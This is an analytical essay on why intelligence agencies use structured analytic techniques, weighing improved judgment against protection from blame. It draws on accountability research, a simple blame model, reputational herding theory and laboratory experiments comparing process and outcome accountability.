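# Process accountability and blame avoidance as motives for structured analytic methods

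## Structured analytic techniques and the two purposes of a record

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning visible. Intelligence agencies are its best-known users. For example, an analyst judging from partial and possibly false reports whether a foreign army is about to attack would write down her explanations, evidence and assumptions instead of relying on experience alone. Armies use similar procedures to plan operations.

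The written record of a structured analysis can serve two purposes. It may improve the judgment, because writing out the alternatives makes it harder to overlook one. It may also protect the people who made the judgment, because an analyst or manager whose forecast fails can use it to show that they did everything a careful person would have done. Agencies usually justify the techniques by the first purpose. The questions here are how far each purpose explains the use of the techniques, and whether the techniques achieve either.

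Several techniques recur in the handbooks. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the beliefs a conclusion depends on and ask what would follow if each were false. In devil's advocacy, one person builds the best available case against the group's view. A red team reasons as an adversary would, or attacks its own side's plan. In a premortem, a team imagines that its judgment has already proved wrong and writes down how that happened.

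### A matrix at work

Analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, leaves the fullest record of any structured analytic technique. Its central rule is that analysts should try to eliminate explanations rather than gather support for a favourite, because a single fact often fits several explanations.

In an invented case, a foreign state's reactor stops running on 3 March. It may have stopped for planned refuelling, because of a technical fault, or so that the operators could take the fuel out early, as they would if they wanted plutonium suitable for weapons. By August an analyst has five items of evidence and marks each as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each of these three hypotheses.

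| Evidence | Planned refuelling | Technical fault | Early removal for plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Satellite images show no vapour from the cooling tower since 3 March | C | C | C |
| 2. The published schedule put the next refuelling eleven months later | I | C | C |
| 3. The operator placed an urgent order for pump seals | C | C | I |
| 4. In July, shielded casks left the site for a reprocessing plant | I | I | C |
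| 5. An official told an agent that a pump had failed | I | C | I |
| Items against the hypothesis | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each step leaves something behind:

1. She writes down the hypotheses before weighing them. A supervisor can later see whether the true explanation was ever on the list.
2. She lists the evidence, with a note on the quality of each source. The supervisor can see what she had and what she lacked.
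3. She fills in the matrix row by row. The first row turns out to be worthless for choosing between the hypotheses, although it is the most certain fact in the table. Anyone who disagrees with a mark can point to the cell.
4. She counts the items against each hypothesis. The technical fault survives best, with one.
5. She tests how much the ranking depends on single items. Without the official's remark, the fault and the plutonium hypothesis tie at one item each. Without the order for seals as well, nothing counts against the plutonium hypothesis, and it leads. Both are things a government could plant, and she writes that down.
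6. She reports that a fault is likely, and names the signs that would change her mind, such as a release of krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a plant reprocesses spent fuel.

Suppose that the state turns out to have been making plutonium. The supervisor opens the file and finds the right hypothesis on the list, the casks in row 4 and a warning that two items might be deception. The analyst was wrong, but the file gives her a good defence. However, she could have produced an identical file by settling on a fault as the explanation in the first week of March and filling in the matrix to match in August. Unless someone dated the entries, the supervisor cannot tell whether the matrix led to the conclusion or was filled in afterwards to support it.

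### Answering for process, for outcome, or for both

Whether the analyst needs such a defence depends on what she must answer for. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments or actions to someone who can reward or punish. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) break it into four questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing?

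Accountability takes three forms, depending on what the analyst is judged for. Under process accountability, her superiors judge how she reached her conclusion, whatever its result, including whether she considered alternatives and described her sources fairly. Under outcome accountability, they judge whether she was right, however she got there. Under hybrid accountability, they judge both, with stated weights that an organization can adjust to the task. The analyst in the reactor case passes on process, fails on outcome, and gets a mark under a hybrid system that depends on the weights.

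Tetlock and Mellers lay out the case for each side. Advocates of process accountability argue that it is unfair to punish people for events they could not control, and that doing so leads forecasters to play safe by following the consensus or to keep defending an early mistake. People may also manipulate the scores. When H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services. Accuracy is also hard to score in intelligence, because a warning looks false if a government acts on it and prevents the attack.

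Advocates of outcome accountability reply that a rough measure of accuracy is better than none, and that judging analysts by outcomes leaves them free to find methods that are not in any guideline. They worry that process accountability hardens into ritual, with "Potemkin-village facades" that deflect awkward questions from outside while analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous to their superiors. Tetlock and Mellers do not take a side, and want agencies to test any new system of accountability in controlled field trials first.

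### How visible tradecraft became a requirement

Congress moved US intelligence agencies toward process accountability with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, passed after the inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment of Iraq's weapons. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. Congress gave the Director 180 days to set up a process ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis of their own conclusions "as appropriate". It noted that this is commonly called "red-team analysis", a wider use of the term than in the handbooks.

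In the same act, Congress told the Director to make a person or office responsible for analytic integrity. That person or office may not help produce any specific finished report, and must regularly review reports in detail. The reviewers are to check whether a report drew on all available sources, described their reliability, expressed its uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternative analyses, but the list does not include whether the report's judgment came true.

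The Director's office (ODNI) turned these duties into Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Director at the time, Mike McConnell, issued the first version on 21 June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. A later Director, James Clapper, replaced it in January 2015 with ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which, with later technical amendments, has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and grounded in all available sources, and it must implement and exhibit nine tradecraft standards. A report meets these if it:

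1. properly describes the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. properly expresses and explains the uncertainty of its main judgments;
3. distinguishes intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments;
4. incorporates analysis of alternatives;
5. shows its relevance to the customer and addresses implications;
6. uses clear and logical argument;
7. explains how its judgments have changed or stayed the same;
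8. makes accurate judgments and assessments;
9. uses visual information where appropriate.

Standards 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 concern how the analyst reasoned and how openly the report shows it. Standards 5 and 9 concern the report's usefulness to the reader. Only standard 8 concerns accuracy, and ODNI limits this to the most accurate judgment possible with the information available. An evaluator can mostly check the other eight from the report on the day it appears. The 2007 version had eight standards, one of them on accuracy, and Tetlock and Mellers read it as a system of process accountability.

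The accuracy standard directly addresses self-protection by stating that analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". ODNI also defines words of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and notes that clear wording lets others assess accuracy once the facts are known. Judgments can therefore be scored for accuracy, but the directive does not require agencies to do this. ODNI does require every agency to run a programme of product evaluation with the standards as its core criteria. It has a rating scale for these evaluations, but the document defining the scale does not appear to be public, according to van Gelder (2019).

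The directive also does not name any structured technique. Analysts must use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but they choose which ones. The methods come from handbooks such as the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009, which sorts them into diagnostic, contrarian and imaginative techniques. A matrix like the one above is an obvious way to satisfy standard 4, and an evaluator can recognize it at a glance.

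Congress has since tied the standards more closely to people's careers. A December 2022 law, a note to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, ordered annual training in Directive 203 and had agency heads certify whether all their analysts had completed it. Heads of analysis also had to report how compliance counts in performance evaluations, bonuses and promotions. Three years later, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) made the training a separate course that must teach analysts how to report breaches. It also asked for a yearly list of every report that had prompted a complaint to the ombudsman. The intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive itself into statute, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*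 (2026).

Superiors can also apply such standards long after publication. In February 2026 CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports, according to Lyngaas's CNN article *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026). The president's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and an internal review agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. In *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian, a former senior intelligence officer examined the three reports that the agency had released and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advocacy. Both the charge and the defence concerned how the analysts had worked. A record of sound process protects an analyst only to the extent that those with power over her accept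 it as sound.

### What advocates claim for the record

Advocates of the techniques openly value a defensible record. Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, argues in an article for Centrum Balticum, a think tank on the Baltic Sea region, that "intuition without discipline cannot be audited or defended". He recommends the standard textbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, to new analysts. He says critics who doubt that the techniques make assessments more accurate misunderstand the main purpose, which is to improve the "quality, transparency, and defensibility of reasoning".

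Defensibility in Gustafson's sense differs somewhat from protection from blame. A commander who can see the assumptions behind an estimate can decide how far to trust it. On this account, a "traceable record" also improves accuracy indirectly, because reviewers can go back after the event, as the UK Cabinet Office does, and give analysts feedback that improves their forecasts. This works only if someone compares the old files with what happened. If reviewers check only that the files are complete, analysts learn to keep complete files but do not get that feedback. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* defends tradecraft but warns that it may become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

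### Telling the two purposes apart

Showing what a technique does takes different evidence from showing why people use it. To test whether a technique improves judgment, researchers would randomly assign analysts to work with or without it and compare their judgments with what happened. To test whether it protects analysts from blame, they would show reviewers the same failed judgment with and without the matrix and ask how much blame the analyst deserves. A technique could improve judgment, protect analysts, do both, or do neither.

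When and how analysts use a structured technique indicates their motives. Those who mainly want to be right are likely to use it early, on the hardest questions, and even when no one will read the file, while those who want cover are likely to use it where an audit or scandal is probable, and often after they have made up their minds. If analysts use it to avoid blame, they should also use it less when a change in the law removes the penalty for error, even though the questions are as hard as before. The strongest evidence of blame avoidance would be someone choosing an option they privately think is worse because it is easier to defend, since a wish for accuracy cannot explain that choice.

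What organizations measure is weaker evidence. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found that the agencies strongly promoted the techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis. An agency that mainly wanted a procedure to point to would behave this way, but so might one that cared about accuracy and found it hard to measure. The researchers concede that assessing the techniques is difficult.

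## Why a documented procedure protects the person who follows it

An analyst who fears blame can have good reason to use a method she knows is less accurate than her own judgment. The example below uses hypothetical figures to show when this is so.

### A small model of blame

Suppose an analyst's own judgment is right 70 percent of the time and the standard method 65 percent of the time. If she errs without a written record, she receives 10 units of blame, in the form of bad reviews and lost promotions, compared with 4 if she followed the method and can show the file. Nobody blames her when she is right, so her expected blame is the chance of an error times the blame for it.

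| Choice | Chance of error | Blame for an error | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, no record | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Standard method, if right 65% of the time | 35% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Standard method, if right 75% of the time | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |

If the documented method is right 65 percent of the time and the alternative is right 70 percent of the time, an analyst who wants only to limit blame still picks the method, and her agency gets five more errors in every hundred judgments.

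The general condition is short. Let p be the chance that her own judgment is right, q the chance that the method is right, B the blame for an undocumented error, and d the share of that blame that the record removes. She prefers the method when (1 − q)(1 − d)B is less than (1 − p)B. B cancels out, which leaves:

d > (p − q) / (1 − q)

With accuracies of 70 and 65 percent, the right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14 percent. The less accurate method is the safer choice if its record cuts the blame by more than that, from 10 units to below about 8.6. The record in the example cuts it by 60 percent, so she would accept any method that was right more than a quarter of the time.

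Most analysts also want to be right. Suppose each error brings an analyst an additional loss, from regret or harm to her country, that no file reduces. She then relies on her own judgment instead of the method only if this loss exceeds 32 units per error, more than three times the full blame. The threshold is so high because the method causes few extra errors, while the file reduces her blame for every error she makes.

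If the method is right 75 percent of the time, an analyst who cares only about accuracy will choose it, and so will one who cares only about avoiding blame. A manager can't tell from adoption alone which motive an analyst had. Adoption points to blame avoidance only when the user believes the method is less accurate than the alternative. The accounting scholar Michael Power calls this kind of self-protection secondary risk management, and the political scientist Christopher Hood counts protocols among officials' strategies for avoiding blame.

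Analysts can also protect themselves by making errors hard to prove. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, a companion article to their chapter on accountability, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that agencies facing capricious blame will rationally write estimates that no event could refute. They invent an estimate that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats but may shift sharply toward confrontation or conciliation, which would fit almost anything the regime did. A documented procedure instead reduces the blame after someone has established an error.

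### Why a shared error costs less

The model assumes that superiors blame people less for errors made while following a documented procedure. They might do so out of fairness, or because they wrote the procedure themselves. Economists have found another reason, which applies even if everyone assigning blame is rational and self-interested.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy each other's investments and ignore their own private information. Moreno de Barreda (2011) works through a simple version in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Two managers, here called Ana and Ben, decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or less able, and neither knows which. Each receives a private signal that the investment is good or bad. An able manager's signal is usually right, while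 a less able manager's is noise. If both are able, they always receive the same signal because they see the same evidence. Employers watch both decisions and the result, then revise their opinion of each manager.

Ana has nobody to copy, so she follows her signal, which is bad, and declines. Ben's signal is good. The two signals cancel out, so he thinks the investment equally likely to succeed or fail. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and that employers expect Ben to act on his own signal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability they will assign to his being able, which starts at 50 percent:

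| Ben's decision | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, unlike Ana | 53% | 13% |
| Declines, like Ana | 65% | 46% |

Ben expects to end up at 33 percent if he invests and 56 percent if he declines, so he declines. If he contradicts Ana, employers know that the two cannot both be able, and if he turns out to be wrong, they conclude that he is probably the weaker one. If he agrees with Ana and both are wrong, they may still both be able managers whom the market surprised. Moreno de Barreda's phrase for this is "share the blame". Ben even gains less from being right alone than from being right along with Ana. This hurts his employer, because nobody uses what he knew.

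Scharfstein and Stein thought that reputational herding depended on able managers receiving similar signals. In a comment on their paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this condition is necessary only in the special case where a manager's signal tells her nothing about her own ability. In other cases, managers herd even when their signals are independent.

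A standard method can serve the same purpose as Ana's decision. If an analyst follows it and fails, her superiors can conclude that the question was too hard for any competent analyst. If she departs from it and fails, they have a reason to doubt her in particular. This extends the theory beyond investments, and the original model doesn't include written records. But without a written record, the analyst may be unable to prove that she did what others would have done.

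In a later model, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, decision makers with a high reputation herd less, partly because their standing protects them if things go badly. This suggests that a new recruit needs the protection of the matrix more than a celebrated analyst does.

People also copy each other for honest reasons. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes investors who care only about returns and who see each other's choices but not each other's information. If the first two invest, the third should too, even if her own information is unfavourable, because their choices together outweigh it. Everyone after her is in the same position. If each investor's private signal is right 55 percent of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43 percent of the time. An agency that adopts a technique because other agencies use it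 may likewise believe that those agencies know something about its accuracy. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to infer the motive behind such a trade from data on holdings and prices.

### How people respond to having to justify themselves

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how expecting to have to explain themselves changes what people say and how they think. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a theory that people respond to this expectation in one of three ways, depending on whether they know what their audience thinks and whether they have already committed themselves.

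People who know the audience's view and have not yet taken a position tend to adopt that view, since this takes little effort and is easy to defend. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that some do so deliberately and snap back like an elastic band once the audience has gone. People who do not know the audience's view and have not yet taken a position tend toward preemptive self-criticism. They look for objections a well-informed critic might raise and pay more attention to evidence that does not fit. People who must answer for something they can no longer change turn to defensive justification and collect reasons why they were right.

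Timing affects the benefit as well as the motive. *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's 1985 review, reports that people in his murder-trial study thought more carefully only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. An analyst who fills in a matrix in March, for a reviewer whose opinion she does not know, is in a good position to criticize her own reasoning. If she waits until August, after months of telling colleagues that the reactor had a fault, she is more likely to use the matrix to defend herself.

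Process accountability may encourage less careful thought when analysts know from a written standard what their evaluators want to see. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory participants under process accountability did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good. They had to find an approach that would stand up to any critic, which encouraged careful thought. Employees of an organization with established practices can simply follow them. This gives them what Patil and colleagues call "political cover", since they did everything by the book even if the result is bad.

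People can also avoid giving an answer at all. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green and colleagues (2000) examined passing the decision to someone else, postponing it and leaving the situation. Someone who follows a long procedure can postpone a decision and still appear diligent.

### The dispute over what to judge

If process accountability shields analysts from blame by design, an agency might prefer to judge them by results. In their chapter, Tetlock and Mellers examine this choice with a simple pay model. An analyst's output is her effort plus noise, and her pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate times her output. Under process accountability the bonus rate is zero. The noisier the world, the more she prefers the fixed salary, because a bonus would make her pay depend partly on luck. It is less clear what the government should prefer. It does not want to pay for luck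 either, but in an unpredictable world it also has more to gain by passing responsibility for mistakes down to the agencies, and from there to the analysts.

When analysts are scored on accuracy, their managers could raise the scores by adding easy questions or by reclassifying misses as "almost right" or "just off on timing", just as managers at Heinz shifted shipments to protect their bonuses. Analysts who compete for scores might withhold information from each other, although scoring whole teams would reduce this. Under process accountability, supervisors may suppress unwelcome information, and reviewers may miss errors because they all think alike or fear their superiors.

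Advocates of outcome accountability emphasize its value to dissenters. Colleagues can label someone who defies the consensus "process deficient", which may damage her career long before she turns out to be right. A system that scores accuracy could make up for this later. In the herding example, it would reward Ben for being right when Ana is wrong, even though concern for his reputation encourages him to agree with her.

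People's preferences between process and outcome accountability depend heavily on how much they trust the people being held accountable. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which managers favoured outcome accountability for people they suspected of cheating. American liberals wanted it for corporate personnel managers, and conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When participants learned that the people being held accountable had manipulated their numbers, those who had trusted them blamed the system, while those who had distrusted them called for stricter targets. These preferences are little evidence of which system produces better judgments.

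Scoring intelligence analysts raises further objections, and Tetlock and Mellers have answers to most of them:

- Chance events can make a sound forecast look foolish and a far-fetched theory look brilliant. Over many forecasts, luck tends to even out, so a long record protects the unlucky analyst and exposes the lucky one.
- Deadlines are arbitrary. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the shorter period and still closer than most colleagues. Agencies can reduce the problem by having analysts give probabilities for precisely defined events, so that nobody can argue later about what they meant.
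- Many events are unique, and one event cannot refute a forecast of 90 percent. Reviewers can still check whether the events to which an analyst gives 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time.
- Some errors are worse than others, so an analyst may exaggerate a threat and later claim to have made "the right mistake". The agency can ask policymakers to choose how much each kind of error should count, and leave the probabilities honest.

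These answers do not cover every case. If an analyst forecasts the effects of a policy that the government never adopts, there is no result to score. Governments can also make a false forecast come true by acting on it. An agency would have to leave such questions unscored, including some that policymakers care about most.

Judging by results also fails if the judges react only to the latest disaster. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics push agencies to warn more readily after a missed attack and less readily after a false alarm. Agencies then trade one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. A documented procedure is attractive because people who followed it can defend themselves whether they are accused of missing a threat or of raising a false alarm.

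### Predictions that separate the motives

The blame model yields sharper tests than whether analysts adopt the method. One is when they write the record. Suppose again that the method is right 65 percent of the time, but that the analyst follows her own judgment and completes the matrix afterwards. She is still wrong 30 percent of the time and receives only 4 units of blame for a mistake, so her expected blame is 1.2, compared with 1.4 if she used the method. If reviewers cannot tell the difference, an analyst who wants cover and thinks the method less accurate than her own judgment should fill in the matrix late. If she thinks the method is right 75 percent of the time, using it properly lowers her expected blame to 1.0, so even a purely self-protective analyst has reason to start early. Dated drafts would therefore show whether she relied on the method, but early use alone would not prove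 that she cared about accuracy.

Analysts should also use structured methods more when they are more exposed to blame. Suppose each error brings an analyst a further loss of 40 units that a record does not reduce. With the original blame figures, her expected total loss is 15.0 if she trusts her own judgment and 15.4 if she uses the 65 percent method, so she trusts herself. If an inquiry doubles the blame for every error, with or without a record, the totals become 18.0 and 16.8, and she switches to the method. The method is no more accurate than before, so an analyst who cared only about being right would not switch because of the inquiry. A test of this prediction has to hold the importance of the question fixed, because people who want to be right also take more trouble over important questions. Randomly choosing which reports face review would do this, if analysts learned the result before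 starting work.

A method protects its user if reviewers accept it, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The third prediction is therefore that if people mainly want protection, untested methods should spread as easily as tested ones, and a method that fails a test should stay in use until reviewers stop accepting it. People who want accuracy should ask for tests and drop the methods that fail, although they too may adopt an untested method because they assume that others have checked it. In their 2011 article, Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence that structured techniques had the benefits assumed in compulsory training courses. They also proposed comparing supervisors' ratings of how analysts reason with the accuracy of those analysts' later judgments, a test that needed no new technique.

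## Laboratory experiments on answering for process or for results

Since the early 1990s, researchers have compared process and outcome accountability in the laboratory. The tasks are simpler than an intelligence estimate, but the researchers usually know the right answers and assign people to groups at random. They can therefore tell whether accountability itself changed people's judgments.

Markman and Tetlock's *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (2000) describes a simple experiment of this kind. Four times, 51 psychology students chose between two companies' shares and saw how their choice turned out. Each student received instructions in a sealed envelope. One group read that the experimenter would briefly interview them about how and why they had decided, then give them a "Quality of Reasoning Score". Another group read that they would be interviewed about their results,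 with a printout showing how other students had done. A third group read that their decisions were confidential.

Compared with the outcome group, the process group put less money into choices that had nearly failed and more into choices that had nearly succeeded. However, the experimenters had arranged for every student to have one clear win, one clear loss, one near win and one near loss, so the near wins and near losses did not reflect the students' skill. The experiment shows that accountability changed what the students paid attention to, but not that it made them more accurate.

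### Money in a losing project

People who have put money into a failing project often add more, a tendency psychologists call escalating commitment. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of reducing it. People who had to answer for how they decided put less new money into a losing course of action than people who had to answer for the results. Simonson and Staw argued that those judged on results needed to justify their earlier mistake, while those judged on process expected a good evaluation if they decided properly, even if the project failed.

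If Simonson and Staw were right, protection from blame can itself improve judgment, because someone who can fail safely has less reason to defend a mistake. Making bad results less threatening was among the three techniques that worked best in their study. Another technique resembled a structured analytic one, with participants writing a detailed outline of the advantages and disadvantages of each option. Simonson and Staw suggested that general instructions may not be enough, and that people may need to be directed to the parts of a decision that matter.

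The main result did not replicate in two later experiments. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, planned to extend it by combining the two kinds of accountability. They kept as close as they could to the original materials and procedure but did not find the effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and stronger accountability than the original, and again did not find it.

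Escalating commitment may be less common than psychologists thought. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) repeated the 1976 experiment that first demonstrated it, and the 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. An earlier experimenter had reported that accountability reduced people's tendency to avoid losses even when doing so is irrational. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (2023), Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt found no effect of either kind of accountability on this tendency in two experiments.

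*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment in which Pitesa and Thau tested a direct conflict of interest. Participants made simulated investments on someone else's behalf and could choose risks that would probably earn themselves a profit but lose the other person money. Those who expected to explain the result chose such risks more often than those who expected to explain their reasoning. Unlike the analyst in the blame model, these participants could gain only by doing something they would find hard to justify.

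### Using the information well

In many of the experiments, people learn to predict a number from several clues. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, asked people to estimate how poisonous an invented bug was, on a scale from 0 to 50. The clues were the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. In an elemental task, each feature adds the same amount of poison whatever the other features are. In a configural task, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Their two formulas give these results as features go from zero to their maximum, starting with the most important:

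| Features at maximum | Poison, elemental task | Poison, configural task |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 2 |
| Two | 35 | 4 |
| Three | 45 | 35 |
| Four | 50 | 50 |

People can solve the elemental task by working out the weight of each feature and adding the weights up. This fails in the configural task, where remembering similar bugs works better.

de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies with tasks of this general kind. In one, students predicted how popular different phones were, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real popularity scores. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, but this advantage did not extend to configural ones. Patil and colleagues describe the configural result as a win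 for outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ.

These studies compared process with outcome accountability, so they cannot show whether process accountability helps or outcome accountability harms. Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no special accountability. Participants made 250 practice guesses about bugs and saw the right answer after each one. On 20 randomly chosen trials, the process accountability group had to explain their guesses well enough for someone else to reproduce them. All participants then judged new bugs without feedback.

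In the configural task (144 participants), the average error on new bugs was 6.2 points for people who justified their guesses and 5.5 for people who did not. In the elemental task (110 participants), where the researchers expected justification to help, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. In both tasks, the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that justification had no benefit. People were slightly less confident just after giving a justification, but they did not change their strategy.

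Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how much information each justification contained and found that this was unrelated to accuracy, so grading the explanations on that basis would not have shown who was accurate. This is a small version of the test that Tetlock and Mellers proposed for supervisors' ratings of analysts.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability appears better because outcome accountability makes judgment worse. If so, an agency that does not score its analysts would gain little accuracy by judging them on process. However, the researchers paid all participants for accuracy, so even the comparison group was partly accountable for results. Twenty justifications may also have been too few to change how people thought.

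Three older experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) fit this interpretation. People who had to justify their procedure used more of the available information, which helped when the information was relevant, but they also used irrelevant details more often. Outcome accountability mainly added noise to people's judgments. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, process accountability did not make judgments more accurate overall. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning that people's probabilities were closer to how often events happened. In another it improved discrimination, meaning that people better separated events that happened from those that did not.

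Irrelevant details are a problem for structured techniques because a long list of evidence looks thorough whether or not the items bear on the question. The analyst in the reactor case avoided this problem by noticing that the missing vapour fitted all three hypotheses. Listing her evidence would not, by itself, have helped her notice this.

Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) used a more realistic task. Students judged people from interviews, and the researchers tested how well these judgments predicted supervisors' ratings of the same people's job performance. Having to answer for procedure made the students more attentive, which is the usual explanation for their better judgments. Researchers disagree about whether process accountability generally makes people look at more information. Dalla Via and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements and found that they searched more under process than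 under outcome accountability, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no such difference in what people looked up.

### Following a poor rule, abandoning a good one

Most of these experiments left participants free to decide what a good procedure was. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) added the norms that organizations impose. They asked students to predict the performance of job applicants, either on a task that needed abstract thinking or on one that needed orderly work, with 79 students in each experiment. The main qualification that Sluga draws from their work in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis on accountability, is that people who answer for results do better if evaluators prescribe a specific standard that does not suit the task.

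Patil, Tetlock and Mellers also warned of the opposite error, "reckless deviation", in which people abandon a practice that works. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) had shown how this might happen. They gave people an explicit rule for making predictions, and those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use it because they were looking for something better. Setting the rule aside is wise only if their own ideas are more accurate.

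In the bug experiments, the formula never changed, so a method that worked at the start kept working, but intelligence analysts may use a method that worked against one government and fails against its successor. Patil and colleagues argue that people who answer for process concentrate on the steps and on their duties, so they apply a good procedure reliably but are slow to notice when it stops working. People who answer for results experiment more but pay less attention to how they succeeded, which makes it harder for colleagues to copy them.

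Patil and colleagues also object that the experimental groups may have differed in more than accountability. Process groups often expected an interview in which someone would listen to their reasoning, while some outcome groups only had a chance of a bonus, which may have conveyed less respect. A small change of wording can have a similar effect, such as asking people to "help us to understand" their views instead of telling them to defend them.

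Stress has less support as an explanation. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that people under outcome accountability do worse because they fear failing for reasons beyond their control. The only study in Sluga's review that measured stress, by Häusser and colleagues, found similar levels under process and outcome accountability. Sluga also notes that independent researchers have repeated almost none of this work.

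Pooling the experiments does not settle whether process or outcome accountability leads to better performance. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments from seven studies and found no overall difference. The average favoured outcome accountability by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 in its favour to 0.03 in favour of process accountability. However, about 96 percent of the variation between the experiments reflected real differences rather than chance. The interval is about as narrow as one experiment with 1,080 people would give, so it does not show how much the experiments disagree.

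Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by task complexity. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six complex tasks, while process accountability did better by 0.96 in the three simple ones. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the phone task as one of the most complex, although de Langhe and colleagues had found process accountability better whenever the clues simply added together.

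The data also appear to contain errors. The list of experiments shows 80 people in the outcome group of the interview study and none in the process group. Its last entry repeats the group sizes of a forecasting study. The groups add up to 1,362 people, but the stated total is 1,080. The split by complexity is therefore a weak basis for deciding how to judge analysts.

### When accountability makes people criticize themselves

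Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the earlier research in 1999 and named conditions under which accountability is likely to prompt self-critical thought. An agency that prescribes structured techniques meets only some of them:

| Condition | In an agency with written standards |
|---|---|
| People do not know the audience's views | Analysts know which methods reviewers approve of, and often what their managers think the answer is |
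| They learn that they must justify themselves before they judge | Analysts know that reviewers may evaluate any report, but many formed a view of the country years ago |
| The audience cares about process | Most tradecraft standards concern how analysts reason and how openly they show it |
| The audience is well informed | Reviewers know tradecraft but may know little about the country |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Congress requires the reviews, though analysts may doubt the motives behind a particular one |

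The agency differs most from the laboratory on the first condition, that people do not know their audience's view. In Tetlock's 1983 experiment, people's private notes on controversial issues showed more complex thinking when this condition was met.

Knowing which method an audience prefers can also make people less flexible. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment that simulated an advertising agency's meetings. It explains that account managers and researchers tend to favour numbers and analysis, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify themselves can lead people to defend their own department's way of deciding, which makes it harder for a group from several departments to agree. An intelligence analyst whose managers value a matrix may likewise defend the matrix.

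An agency could bring its practice closer to the experiments by telling analysts at the start that a knowledgeable reader will question their reasoning, without saying which technique that reader prefers. Directive 203 allows this because it names no techniques. Managers could also withhold their opinion of the answer until the draft is complete. When people know what their audience wants, Sluga proposes making them answer to a second audience with opposing preferences.

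### What a single session leaves out

These experiments can't show how strong the incentive in the blame model is, because a student who reasoned badly in a one-hour session might have felt embarrassed for a few minutes, but her career didn't depend on the result. The participants also didn't decide whether to create a record, so we can learn little from their behaviour about why analysts adopt a technique.

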